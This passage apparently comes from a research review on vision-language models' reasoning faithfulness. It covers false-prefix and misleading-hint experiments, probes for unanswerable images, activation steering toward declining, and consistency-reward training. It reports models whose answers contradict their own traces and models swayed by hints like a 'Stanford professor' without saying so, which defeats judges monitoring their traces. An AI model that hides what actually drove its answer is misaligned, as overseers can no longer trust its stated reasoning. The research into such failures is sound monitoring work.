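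That was not the usual result for every model. Starting the reasoning with a false statement lowered accuracy substantially overall, and in VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 the probability of the correct option fell close to zero. Adding "but I think" after the false statement reversed much of the drop. An opening that supported the correct answer raised accuracy, so the content of the trace clearly affected the answer.

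The models least misled by false starts also most often gave answers that contradicted their own traces, even on ordinary questions. This helps when the trace is wrong, but would be harmful when the trace contains a valid objection to the image.

The effect also varied by task. When the models had to draw a box around a described object, a false opening to the reasoning cut the overlap with the correct box by 80% for SpaceR, 22% for VLAA-Thinker and 11% for Vision-R1. SpaceR's box moved in the falsely stated direction only 45% of the time, so the false text often made the box less accurate without moving it in that direction.

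Zhao and colleagues could not insert text directly into the traces of closed models such as o3 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, so they told them to begin with the false text. The closed models lost less accuracy than the open ones, and their answers agreed with their traces more often. However, this method resembles re-prompting, which made LLaVA-Med look much less dependent on its reasoning than prefix-forcing did.

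A false caption produced a reply closer to the liver case. The caption said that a picture contained no bananas, but Gemini-2.5-Pro counted four and wrote that the caption contradicted the image. It then concluded that the question was a test of following the user's premise, and answered "0". The answer agreed with the end of the trace, although the model had clearly stated the problem earlier in it.

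### Suppressed reasoning and an "I'm not sure" option

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a short filler passage with no analysis. Across 25 combinations of model and spatial benchmark, accuracy fell in 12, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.25 points and the largest rise was 6.15. Changes were bigger on three general benchmarks, ranging from a loss of 6.41 points to a gain of 4.22.

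Reasoning can affect answers even when accuracy stays similar, since correcting ten answers and spoiling ten others leaves accuracy unchanged. Without reasoning, the models' certainty in their answers also fell, even where their accuracy improved.

The false text might have left the models uncertain but forced to answer, so the researchers added an "I'm not sure" option and told the models to choose it when unsure. The models' average rates of choosing it ranged from 0.6% to 8.1% on ordinary questions and from 0.7% to 8.4% after a false start. Three of the five models chose it less often after a false start.

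Accuracy generally fell when the models had the option to answer "I'm not sure", partly because that answer never counted as correct. But Zhao and colleagues conclude that the false text misled the models rather than just making them unsure. The experiment shows that giving a model a way to decline doesn't by itself correct it once it has accepted a false statement. Every image contained the answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models would use the option for an unsuitable image.

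### Replacing the pictures inside the reasoning

Some models zoom in on parts of an image as they reason, so their traces contain pictures as well as text. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) edited the pictures and the text separately in two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They replaced each close-up with a different region of the image in one test and inserted mistakes into the text in the other. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

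| Benchmark | DeepEyes, wrong text | DeepEyes, wrong close-up | Pixel-Reasoner, wrong text | Pixel-Reasoner, wrong close-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | −13.1 | −1.1 | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| HR-Bench 4K | −13.3 | −0.8 | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | −9.0 | +0.1 | −3.2 | −0.6 |

All the losses from wrong text were statistically significant, but none of the changes from wrong close-ups were. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning. This conclusion is too strong, because the models still had the full image and any text they had written about the original close-up. A model that had already written "the car is red" would have little need for the close-up. Even so, the presence of a close-up of the relevant object in a trace is weak evidence that the answer came from it.

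Correcting the text about an image may not change much either. Uppaal and colleagues rewrote only the reasoning steps that misdescribed the picture. The share of unfaithful descriptions fell, but accuracy held steady. The answers may not have depended on those descriptions, or the rewriting may have helped some answers and harmed others.

### How early a model settles on its answer

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied when models arrive at their answers. They had 18 VLMs from the Qwen and InternVL families each write a full reasoning trace. They then cut the trace before the first step and after each step, and recorded which option the model favoured at each point.

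Many models favoured their final answer before writing anything or within the first few steps, and later steps usually made them more confident in it. When the researchers set no limit on length, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct typically settled on its answer before the first step when it was right and after one step when it was wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the version trained for reasoning, typically took six steps when it was right and one when it was wrong (all four figures are medians).

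Longer traces helped reasoning-trained models with mathematics. On ScienceQA, a set of illustrated school science questions, accuracy was high with little or no reasoning and changed little as the models received more of the trace.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues summarise the effect of reasoning with a measure they call net gain:

Net gain = (wrong answers corrected / answers initially wrong) − (right answers overturned / answers initially right)

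For example, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct initially gave wrong answers to 164 of 436 geometry problems that came with a full written description. Reasoning corrected 96 of those answers (58.5%) and overturned 30 of the 272 that were initially right (11.0%), a difference of 47.5 percentage points. The next table compares these problems with versions in which all the information was in the image.

| Model and problem version | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Net gain |
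|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, full text | 58.5% | 11.0% | 47.5 points |
| Instruct, image only | 51.6% | 30.7% | 20.9 points |
| Thinking, full text | 59.9% | 3.9% | 55.9 points |
| Thinking, image only | 49.4% | 14.8% | 34.6 points |

Both versions of the model overturned far more right answers when they had to get all their information from the picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, these counts contradict the researchers' claim that instruction-tuned models gain most from reasoning when everything is in the image.

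Early commitment can explain only part of these results. The Thinking model answered 29% of the full-text problems correctly before reasoning, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 70% afterwards. Its reasoning clearly changed many answers, though the model may also do badly without a reasoning trace because its training always included one.

If the model in the liver case already favoured "normal" before it began to write, its objection would have had to overturn that preference to change the answer. To test whether the objection had any effect, one could cut the trace before and after it and compare the probability of "normal" at the two points.

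### Whether the trace reveals the influence of misleading text

In a second experiment, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added false hints to geometry problems that appeared entirely in the image. One hint read "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B". They used only problems that a model usually solved without a hint, sampled ten replies with the hint and ten without, and calculated its total effect:

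Total effect = P(hinted answer with the hint) − P(hinted answer without it)

Most of the hints shifted answers towards the false option, although the image contained everything needed to answer. A separate VLM then evaluated the reasoning traces in two tasks. In one, it was told that there might have been a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, it was told nothing about hints and judged whether the model had relied mainly on the image or on text.

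Reasoning-trained models mentioned the hints more often, which made the first task easier. But their long, fluent traces made the second task harder, because reasoning shaped by the hint could look as if it came from the image. Shorter traces from instruction-tuned models mentioned hints less but showed more obvious errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, calculated an angle of 55°, found that 55° was not an option and chose the hinted 90° without mentioning the hint.

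In another case, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking's trace includes the reason it abandoned a correct answer. The model calculated the correct length, checked it, and wrote that the answer should be D, but then chose C because the professor had. The liver trace contains no reason for setting its objection aside.

### Direct and reasoned answers to medical questions

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with reasoned ones for seven models on five medical benchmarks. Direct answers were more accurate in 34 of the 35 comparisons. Asking for reasoning would not have changed accuracy if the reasoning had no effect on the answer. The table gives each model's average.

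| Model | Direct answer | Reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Lingshu-7B | 70.4% | 61.9% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 76.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that models describe subtle medical findings badly and then reason from the bad description. To support this, they gave four open models the location of the relevant region and an expert-level description of the image. On the SLAKE benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 84.5% with reasoning and from 71.9% to 84.4% when it answered directly. The extra information removed the disadvantage of reasoning for three of the four models.

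The direct prompt asked for a single word or phrase, while the other prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. Some benchmark questions are open-ended, so part of the gap may come from how well each format matched the reference answers.

Wu and colleagues also removed the image or replaced it with a black one, and accuracy fell more when the models reasoned first than when they answered directly. They take this to mean that reasoning depends more on the picture. It could also mean that the models used their longer responses to say that they could see nothing, which would count as wrong. Ahmed and colleagues found that demanding brief answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B nearly eliminated such objections.

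### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments arises because they test different things. Cutting or suppressing a trace tests whether the model needs it to reach the answer, whereas changing the trace's conclusion tests whether the model follows it. For example, a model might answer "yes" with or without its original trace, but switch to "no" when the trace is edited to conclude "no". Suppressing the trace would then suggest that it has no effect on the answer, while editing it would suggest that it determines the answer.

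The strength of the competing evidence also matters, because the model still has the image and question and may favour one answer strongly enough to ignore false text in the trace. In SpaceR, the probability of the correct option on the unedited question predicted which answers would stay the same after a false start, with a score of 0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Vision-R1, which followed false starts more readily, the score was 0.637. MedGemma relied more on edited text when the scan was grey, which fits this pattern.

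This gives some reason to expect a trace to influence the answer more when the image is unsuitable, because the image then offers little support for any answer. But the wording of a question such as "Is the liver normal?" may make "yes" likely before the model has used the image at all, and an objection in the trace has to counteract that effect too.

Models still differ after allowing for all this. Zhao's five models began as the same Qwen model and received the same false starts, but only some followed them. Their later training must explain much of that difference.

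### Editing the objection itself

None of these experiments inserted or deleted a sentence saying that the image was unsuitable. Bhowal and colleagues edited only clinical details, and their scoring would have counted a reply that declined to answer as incoherent. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing deletion in *Be Faithful When Response*. They removed one step of a reasoning trace at a time and asked the model again with the same image. But they did this to select training examples and did not report how often answers changed overall. They also used only traces that had led to correct answers on ordinary benchmarks.

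The missing experiment would use unsuitable images and questions with a "cannot tell" option. Researchers would delete any objection to the image from the model's reasoning and see whether the model declined to answer less often. If the reasoning contained no objection, they would insert one, such as "A chest X-ray cannot show whether this liver is normal", and see whether the model declined more often. They would also insert a neutral sentence of similar length to check whether any interruption had the same effect, and insert the same kind of objection into reasoning about a suitable image to check whether the model declined because of the words alone.

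The position of the objection would matter as well. In the liver case, the model objected first and then wrote three more steps. Researchers could make the model answer immediately after the objection in one condition and let it continue reasoning in another. If it declined in the first condition but answered in the second, the objection would be losing its effect during the later reasoning. If it answered just as often in both conditions as it did without any objection, the objection would have had no detectable effect on whether it declined.

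## Evidence from inside the model

A reader often cannot tell from a reply whether the model detected that an image was unsuitable. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. Other researchers have therefore examined the models' activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes the input.

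### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on questions labelled "answerable" or "unanswerable" and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token before the reply begins. They then fit a formula that predicts the label, usually logistic regression:

P(unanswerable) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are fitted weights, and σ converts the result to a probability. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

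A high probe score on new questions means the layer contains information about the label, but the model may not use that information when it answers. The probe may also rely on something correlated with the label, such as the wording of the questions, so careful studies compare it with a classifier that has only the text. A low score is inconclusive too, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

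*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example of information that does not reach the answer. Two models almost never reported pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), yet probes on their last layer detected it with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. The signal was weaker than in models that did report the condition, so it may have been too weak to change the answer.

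### Three possible explanations

Suppose a model calls a liver normal on the basis of a chest X-ray. Its internal state could explain this in three ways:

- **No detection:** The model's internal state is much the same as it would be for a suitable image. Probes for the mismatch should then fail.
- **Question wording:** The internal state reflects the mismatch, but the wording of the question determines the answer. Ahmed and colleagues describe mirages in similar terms, as answers about the image that the question makes most likely. Rewording the question should then change the reply.
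- **Answering habit:** The internal state reflects the mismatch, but training has made any answer more probable than declining. Making it clear that declining is acceptable should then change the reply, even if the question stays the same.

When researchers cut models' reasoning traces short, they found that many models favoured an answer before they started to write. A model that does this could fit any of the three.

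### Signs that the image is not enough

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tests for detection most directly. It uses 1,852 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable because the relevant detail is missing, hidden or too unclear. When the prompt didn't mention declining, eight open models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and three closed models declined 16.3%.

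The researchers then asked the models whether a viewer could reliably answer each question from the image. The open models now rejected 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%. But the open models also rejected 22.8% of the answerable questions and the closed models 31.6%, so some of the improvement came from rejecting more questions overall.

Probes found the same distinction when the prompt didn't ask for a judgment. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model in the liver study, activations at layer 22 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.947. A direction calculated from the judgment prompt worked almost as well on the ordinary prompt (0.940). Classifiers that had only the question or only the image scored about 48%, no better than chance, so the distinction depended on how the question related to the image.

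For these questions, a complete lack of detection is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the dataset may make detection look easier than it usually is. Another Qwen model checked 4,066 candidate unanswerable questions, and He and Chen kept only the 926 it confirmed with high confidence, which favoured gaps that a related model could recognise.

*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) found almost no sign that an older model, InstructBLIP, detects unanswerable questions. The study used 10,000 questions from UNK-VQA, a benchmark in which images and questions were altered to make some questions unanswerable. Measures of confidence, image-question similarity and internal activations all did little or no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. The activation probes covered the question's representation and the component that passes visual information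 to the language model, whereas He and Chen found the clearest signal in the language model's later layers.

Results may depend as much on the benchmark as on the model. He and Chen trained a detector on their own questions, but its AUROC was only 0.577 when they applied it to UNK-VQA. A sign that one kind of detail is missing may not work as a general sign that an image is unsuitable.

The InstructBLIP study also shows that an answer can depend heavily on the image (visual grounding) even when the image doesn't contain enough evidence to support it. Masking the part of the image relevant to the question lowered the model's confidence in its answer by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 for masking a random area of the same size. But the size of this drop was no better than chance at predicting whether the question was answerable (AUROC 0.500).

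### Mirage Probes: was the reply based on the image?

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for an internal difference between replies that used the image and replies that did not. The images were the correct ones, so the study tested visual grounding rather than detection of an unsuitable image.

The researchers assigned the label by asking each question twice, with and without the image. They labelled the reply to the real image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model wrote that it could not answer without the image. They excluded other cases as ambiguous. The label is only a proxy, because a model could guess correctly without an image and still use the image when it has one.

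GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times, and some rewordings changed the label of the reply. The researchers used these cases to pair a mirage-like reply with a non-mirage-like one about the same image and nearly the same question. They probed every layer of the language model in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The table shows how accurately the probes predicted the label after training on these pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

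| Model and benchmark | Training examples available | Probe with image | Classifier using reply text | Probe on difference with and without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 98 | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 48 | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 18 | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 222 | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 314 | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
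| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 202 | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The last column is much less impressive than it looks, because the difference probe uses activations from the run without an image, and the label depends on what the model wrote in that run. The probe could succeed largely by detecting whether the model had written "I cannot see an image".

The probe with the image is a fairer test, and it only modestly outperforms the text classifier. It uses activations from the finished reply, so it does not show what the model had encoded before answering. On the larger dataset without matched pairs, the text classifier beat this probe on every benchmark for both models.

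Combining all layers did worse than probing them separately, and the visual encoder contained no detectable signal. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from a false internal image and others from text alone, but they call their evidence correlational. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the replies changed.

### MedProb: correct answers the model did not give

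In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) tested whether a model's activations indicate the correct medical answer even when its reply is wrong. They trained probes on up to 1,000 labelled questions, using activations from the last input token, before the model had written anything. Every question had a fixed set of options and a suitable image.

In one example, a model described a lobed mass with a bluish, cartilage-like colour, reasoned that this was typical of a cartilaginous tumour and answered "yes". A probe at layer 16 predicted the correct answer, "no". Probes were generally most accurate in later layers, though. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probe accuracy rose from about 50% at layer 0 to 80.4% at layer 28. For MedVLThinker-7B, which is from the same family as the checkpoints in the liver study, it peaked at 79.5% at layer 22.

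The probes were often far more accurate than the models' own answers, partly because of how the probes were trained. Nourbakhsh and colleagues retrained some probes with black images and with images from other questions. The next table compares the accuracy of those retrained probes with the models' own.

| Model and benchmark | Model's answer, real image | Probe, real image | Probe, black image | Probe, mismatched image |
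|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, SLAKE | 69.9% | 82.4% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, VQA-RAD | 68.1% | 76.0% | 68.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6% | 75.3% | 68.4% | 69.1% |

On VQA-RAD, a probe trained on black images scored about as well as the model did with real images. The probe had evidently learned regularities in the questions and answers, which the model had no chance to learn from the same examples. But the probe scored higher with real images, so the activations did contain useful visual information.

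The comparison is fairer when the model is also fine-tuned on the benchmark. The probe then still scored higher than the model on SLAKE (84.7% to 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% to 59.5%), but not on PathVQA, where its lead before fine-tuning had often exceeded 20 points.

The tumour example therefore shows that a correct answer can be recovered from the model's activations even when its written reasoning reaches the wrong one. It does not show that the model first reached "no" and then changed its answer while reasoning. The study also doesn't help choose among the explanations for the liver case, because none of its questions required the model to decline to answer.

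### Changing the instructions and tracking the reasons

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, kept the image and question fixed and varied the instructions. They gave three models 900 questions that could not be answered from their images. Some had a false premise, some depended on missing context, some were vague, and others were subjective or philosophical.

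An LLM judge labelled each reply as attempting an answer or as declining for lack of evidence, for safety or for no clear reason. Each cell below gives the share of replies that declined, followed by the share that gave insufficient evidence as the reason. The instructions came before the question.

| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9%, 8.6% | 26.6%, 18.7% | 34.7%, 24.4% |
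| Refuse if the image lacks evidence | 40.9%, 31.7% | 65.4%, 55.2% | 65.0%, 55.8% |
| Refuse if the request should not be answered | 55.3%, 37.3% | 57.4%, 40.8% | 56.2%, 43.9% |
| Refuse only if the request is unsafe | 27.1%, 16.0% | 32.9%, 19.3% | 33.1%, 23.2% |

The third instruction doesn't mention images or evidence, yet replies citing insufficient evidence became much more common. This supports the answering-habit explanation, because the models could give the relevant reason once they had permission to decline. The questions stayed the same, so their wording alone cannot determine the answer.

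The result would be stronger with a matching set of answerable questions, because the instructions may also have made the models decline questions they could have answered, as a similar instruction did in Ahmed's study. Moving the evidence instruction after the question raised the rate of declining by 14.9 points for Qwen but lowered it by about 8 points for both InternVL models.

The judge also flagged replies that mixed refusal language with an attempted answer. Without an instruction, these made up 1.6% to 2.4% of replies. Ahmed's results imply a far higher rate for the same Qwen model with unrelated images, but that study counted any acknowledgment of a problem, not just refusal language.

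Further training made the models decline far more often, but it also produced more replies that combined refusal language with an attempted answer. After supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, which trains on preferred and rejected replies, the models declined 83.9% to 94.9% of the questions when given no instruction. In the worst case, a third of all replies were mixed in this way.

### Changing activations to make models decline

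Suresh and colleagues also changed activations directly. They took the average activation for questions a model had declined and subtracted the average for questions it had answered. They scaled this difference to a fixed strength and added it during new replies at layer 16 of InternVL3-2B, layer 9 of InternVL3-8B and layer 18 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The share of replies that declined to answer rose under every instruction, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. Random changes of the same size had no comparable effect. Between 43% and 82% of the replies that switched from answering to declining cited insufficient evidence as the reason.

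The models still answered all 704 requests to describe an image, and accuracy on MMMU, a test of academic questions with images, changed by less than half a point. The description requests are an easy test, however, because almost any picture can be described. The added direction also came entirely from unanswerable questions, some of which the models declined and some of which they answered. It may therefore control how readily the models decline rather than whether they detect that the evidence is missing.

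In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on answerable questions more thoroughly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once, to find features linked to declining or answering in LLaVA-1.6-7B. They then strengthened the declining features and weakened the answering features, applying the change more strongly when the declining features were already active.

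The table gives results on UNK-VQA and on a test that pairs questions with incompatible images, which is closer to the liver case.

| Method | UNK-VQA, declined correctly | UNK-VQA, answered correctly | Incompatible image, declined correctly | Suitable image, answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 33.2% | 37.5% | 78.1% | 76.3% |
| Instruction to abstain | 93.8% | 6.1% | 97.1% | 63.0% |
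| Changed features | 50.3% | 31.5% | 84.6% | 75.1% |

Changing the features lowered accuracy by six points on answerable UNK-VQA questions, but by only about one point on the test with incompatible images. The instruction increased declining far more, but it also lowered accuracy much more. The features helped less when the image suited the question but the correct option was missing from the list, so one internal signal probably doesn't cover every reason to decline.

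These experiments show that activations can influence whether the model declines, but they don't prove that the same features normally determine whether it declines. Hasanov and colleagues chose features by comparing questions the model had correctly declined with ones it had correctly answered, so the features may partly represent the choice to decline rather than the mismatch that led to it.

### Question wording or answering habit

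He and Chen's training experiments point to a failure between detecting an unsuitable image and acting on that detection. Ordinary fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 76.7% accuracy in choosing whether to answer or decline. Pulling its activations towards those from the judgment prompt added only 0.7 points. Training the choice directly and making the rest of the reply follow it raised accuracy to 86.3%, and scores on three ordinary image benchmarks changed by less than half a point. On UNK-VQA, though, the model trained this way made the right choice only 55.4% of the time.

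Question wording can mislead a model even when the question is answerable, so a habit of answering cannot explain every error. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of pictures that differed in one detail, such as whether a dog was lying in a meadow or on a bed. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 88.6% of open questions, such as what the dog was lying on. When a yes-or-no question named the wrong detail, the model correctly answered "no" only 48.0% of the time.

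The researchers found neurons in the middle layers that responded differently to words for things absent from the picture. Switching off 900 of them, about 0.26% of the total, lowered the share of correct "no" answers to 41.5%, and doubling their activity raised it to 50.5%. Correct "yes" answers hardly changed, and altering random neurons had little effect. The model therefore used this signal, but strengthening it only slightly reduced the question's influence.

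Other text in the prompt can also affect the answer. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) paired X-rays with clinical histories from patients who had the opposite diagnosis. For most models, this lowered accuracy much more than replacing only the X-ray.

In the liver case, the question's wording and the model's habits could both have favoured "normal". The study did not test the question "What can this film show about the liver?", which would remove the suggested answer, or the original question with a "cannot tell" option, which would make declining acceptable but keep the suggestion.

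## Training experiments that widen or narrow the gap

If a VLM answers questions about unsuitable images out of habit, the habit probably comes from training, and different training should change it. Experiments support this. Training for accuracy alone tends to make a model's answer less consistent with its reasoning trace. Rewarding agreement between the two makes them more consistent, but does not ensure that the model keeps an objection to the image. Training on wrong images does make models decline to answer, sometimes too often.

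### Accuracy up, consistency down

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RLVR and tested checkpoints saved during training. The training set had about 32,000 questions on spatial relations and 15,000 on counting, and some runs added 2,100 geometry problems. The model wrote eight replies to each question. A correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1, and the format alone earned 0.1. The runs made five passes through the data in batches of 512, or roughly 460 to 480 steps if the batch size refers to questions.

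Accuracy on five spatial benchmarks rose during training. An LLM judge counted a reply as consistent if the final judgment in its trace matched its answer. The share of replies that were both correct and consistent generally fell, even on unaltered questions. Since accuracy rose, a growing number of correct answers must have come with traces that did not support them.

Zhao and colleagues plot these results as curves but do not tabulate them. They also found that random seeds sometimes mattered more than the choice of training data, so the direction of the change is better established than its size. The judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with the majority of human annotators on 91.8% of 600 replies. Most of its errors were consistent replies that it labelled inconsistent.

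Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a similar fall in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*. (This is a different team from the one that released the liver study's checkpoints.) They started with a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model trained on written examples of reasoning, then applied RLVR with 9,200 image and video questions. The share of consistent replies fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a video benchmark. Human experts who reviewed 50 examples from each benchmark also found falls, but of only three replies on MathVista and two on MMVU.

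The reward applies to the whole reply, so it can penalise a sound trace that ends in a wrong answer and reinforce a flawed trace that ends in a correct one. In Video-R1-7B, another model trained with RLVR, Huang and colleagues found sound traces with wrong answers in 18.4% of MMVU replies and flawed traces with correct answers in 2.5%. But in Cao's audit, when the trace's conclusion and the answer disagreed, the answer was correct more often, so neither is reliably better.

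### What a model loses by ignoring the image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the loss used in ordinary supervised training, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For a model that uses the image perfectly, the lowest possible average loss is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains given the question Q and the image V. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q). The difference is the information the image adds once the question is known:

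H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Suppose every training question asks whether a liver is normal, every question comes with a CT scan that settles it, and 90% of the livers are normal. A model that reads the scans perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores them does best by giving "yes" a probability of 90%, and its average loss is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

A model gains less from learning to use the image when the answers are more predictable. Ignoring the scans would add 1 bit to its loss if half the livers were normal, but only 0.08 bits if 99% were.

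Even a small gain in accuracy from having the image means that the image helped, so it does not prove that models will ignore images. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, having the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the subject.

Their second argument fits the liver case better, because it applies even to a model that uses images well. Suppose two models read every liver CT perfectly. When shown a chest X-ray, one declines to answer and the other says the liver is normal. The training set contains no chest X-rays paired with liver questions, so both models have a training loss of zero, and the loss does not favour the one that declines.

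Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model fills this gap by answering as if it had the most likely image for the question, but they assume this in their derivation and do not prove it. Training sets may also contain a few unsuitable images. Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025), in *CLIP-UP*, describe the questions in VLM training data only as predominantly answerable.

In one of Ahmed's experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the correct images. Its accuracy on suitable images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate on unsuitable ones rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. The model no longer declined any question that had a suitable image.

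Some of that rise may come from the model learning to write short answers, since telling the original model to answer briefly had a similar effect. Either way, training on a few thousand ordinary examples removed most of the model's objections.

### Reasoning training in text-only models

Text-only models show a similar loss. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer definitively because they have unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. The decline extended to mathematics and science, in which reasoning models are explicitly trained. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

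*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models are poor at abstaining. It finds that their internal states indicate whether a problem can be solved, but the models fail to abstain when it can't. Similarly, probes in VLMs separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones that the models went on to answer.

Both studies date from 2025 and involve no images. The damage may also be superficial, because in the more recent tests by Gu's team, telling a reasoning model to check for missing information removed most of the cases in which it recognised a gap and answered anyway.

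### Rewards for agreement

Several teams have tried to repair the link by rewarding consistency directly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a VLM to compare two replies to a question and output "1" or "2" for the better one. With ordinary RLVR, the model sometimes reasoned that reply 2 was better and then output "1". The researchers added a second VLM to check whether the trace and the answer agreed, and used this reward:

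Final reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

If each component is either 0 or 1, a properly formatted reply gets a reward of 2 if it is correct and consistent, and 1.5 if it is correct but inconsistent. A wrong answer gets only the 0.5 for format, whether or not the trace agrees with it. Zhang and colleagues limited the consistency bonus to correct answers because a separate bonus could give a high reward to a model that was consistently wrong.

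Huang and colleagues check consistency without a judge. Their method, ACRE, is for multiple-choice questions and works as follows:

1. The model writes a trace and chooses an option.
2. The program shuffles the options and returns the question with the same image and the same trace.
3. The model chooses again, without writing a new trace.
4. The program adds a bonus of 1 if both choices are the same and correct, 0.9 if they differ and one is correct, and 0.3 if they are the same but wrong.

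ACRE raised consistency on MathVista to 87.5%, above its level before RLVR. Compared with ordinary RLVR, ACRE raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video benchmarks and 1.5 points on mathematics. The largest accuracy gain was on MMVU, but Huang and colleagues also used MMVU scores to compare settings for the bonus, so that gain is probably somewhat inflated.

The bonus does less to enforce consistency than its name suggests. When the first choice is correct, keeping it after the shuffle adds only 0.1. A trace that led to the wrong option at first but the right one after the shuffle benefits more, because that reply earns 0.9.

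In the shuffling test, the model before RLVR made the same choice after the options were shuffled in only 5.9% of cases on one video benchmark, far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Huang and colleagues explain that traces often end with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)", which points to a different option after the shuffle. The model was apparently copying the letter from its trace, so the low score is evidence that the trace influenced the answer.

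### A separate model to score consistency

Cao and colleagues trained a small text classifier to score consistency, using about 90,000 examples that GPT-5 had labelled. The classifier takes the question, trace and answer and estimates the probability that the trace supports the answer. On held-out examples, it was right 97% of the time for puzzles, 89% for spatial questions and 81% for mathematics.

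Combining this score with the reward for correct answers creates a problem. If all eight replies to a question are correct, they differ only in consistency. Adding the two rewards and then dividing by the standard deviation would magnify even small differences in consistency to full size. Cao and colleagues therefore normalise each reward separately and combine the results:

Advantage = α × (task reward − mean) / SD + β × (consistency reward − mean) / SD

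For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, α was 1 and β was between 0.05 and 0.5, so consistency always had the smaller weight. The table compares ordinary RLVR with this method, called CORA, for two of the four models.

| Benchmark | 3B model, inconsistency | 3B model, accuracy | 7B model, inconsistency | 7B model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 10.4% → 9.1% | 76.0% → 76.5% | 8.1% → 7.4% | 77.8% → 78.2% |
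| MathVision | 25.5% → 25.0% | 19.0% → 19.3% | 15.8% → 8.3% | 13.0% → 17.0% |
| MathVista | 10.1% → 15.1% | 59.4% → 61.3% | 9.9% → 6.5% | 67.9% → 69.3% |
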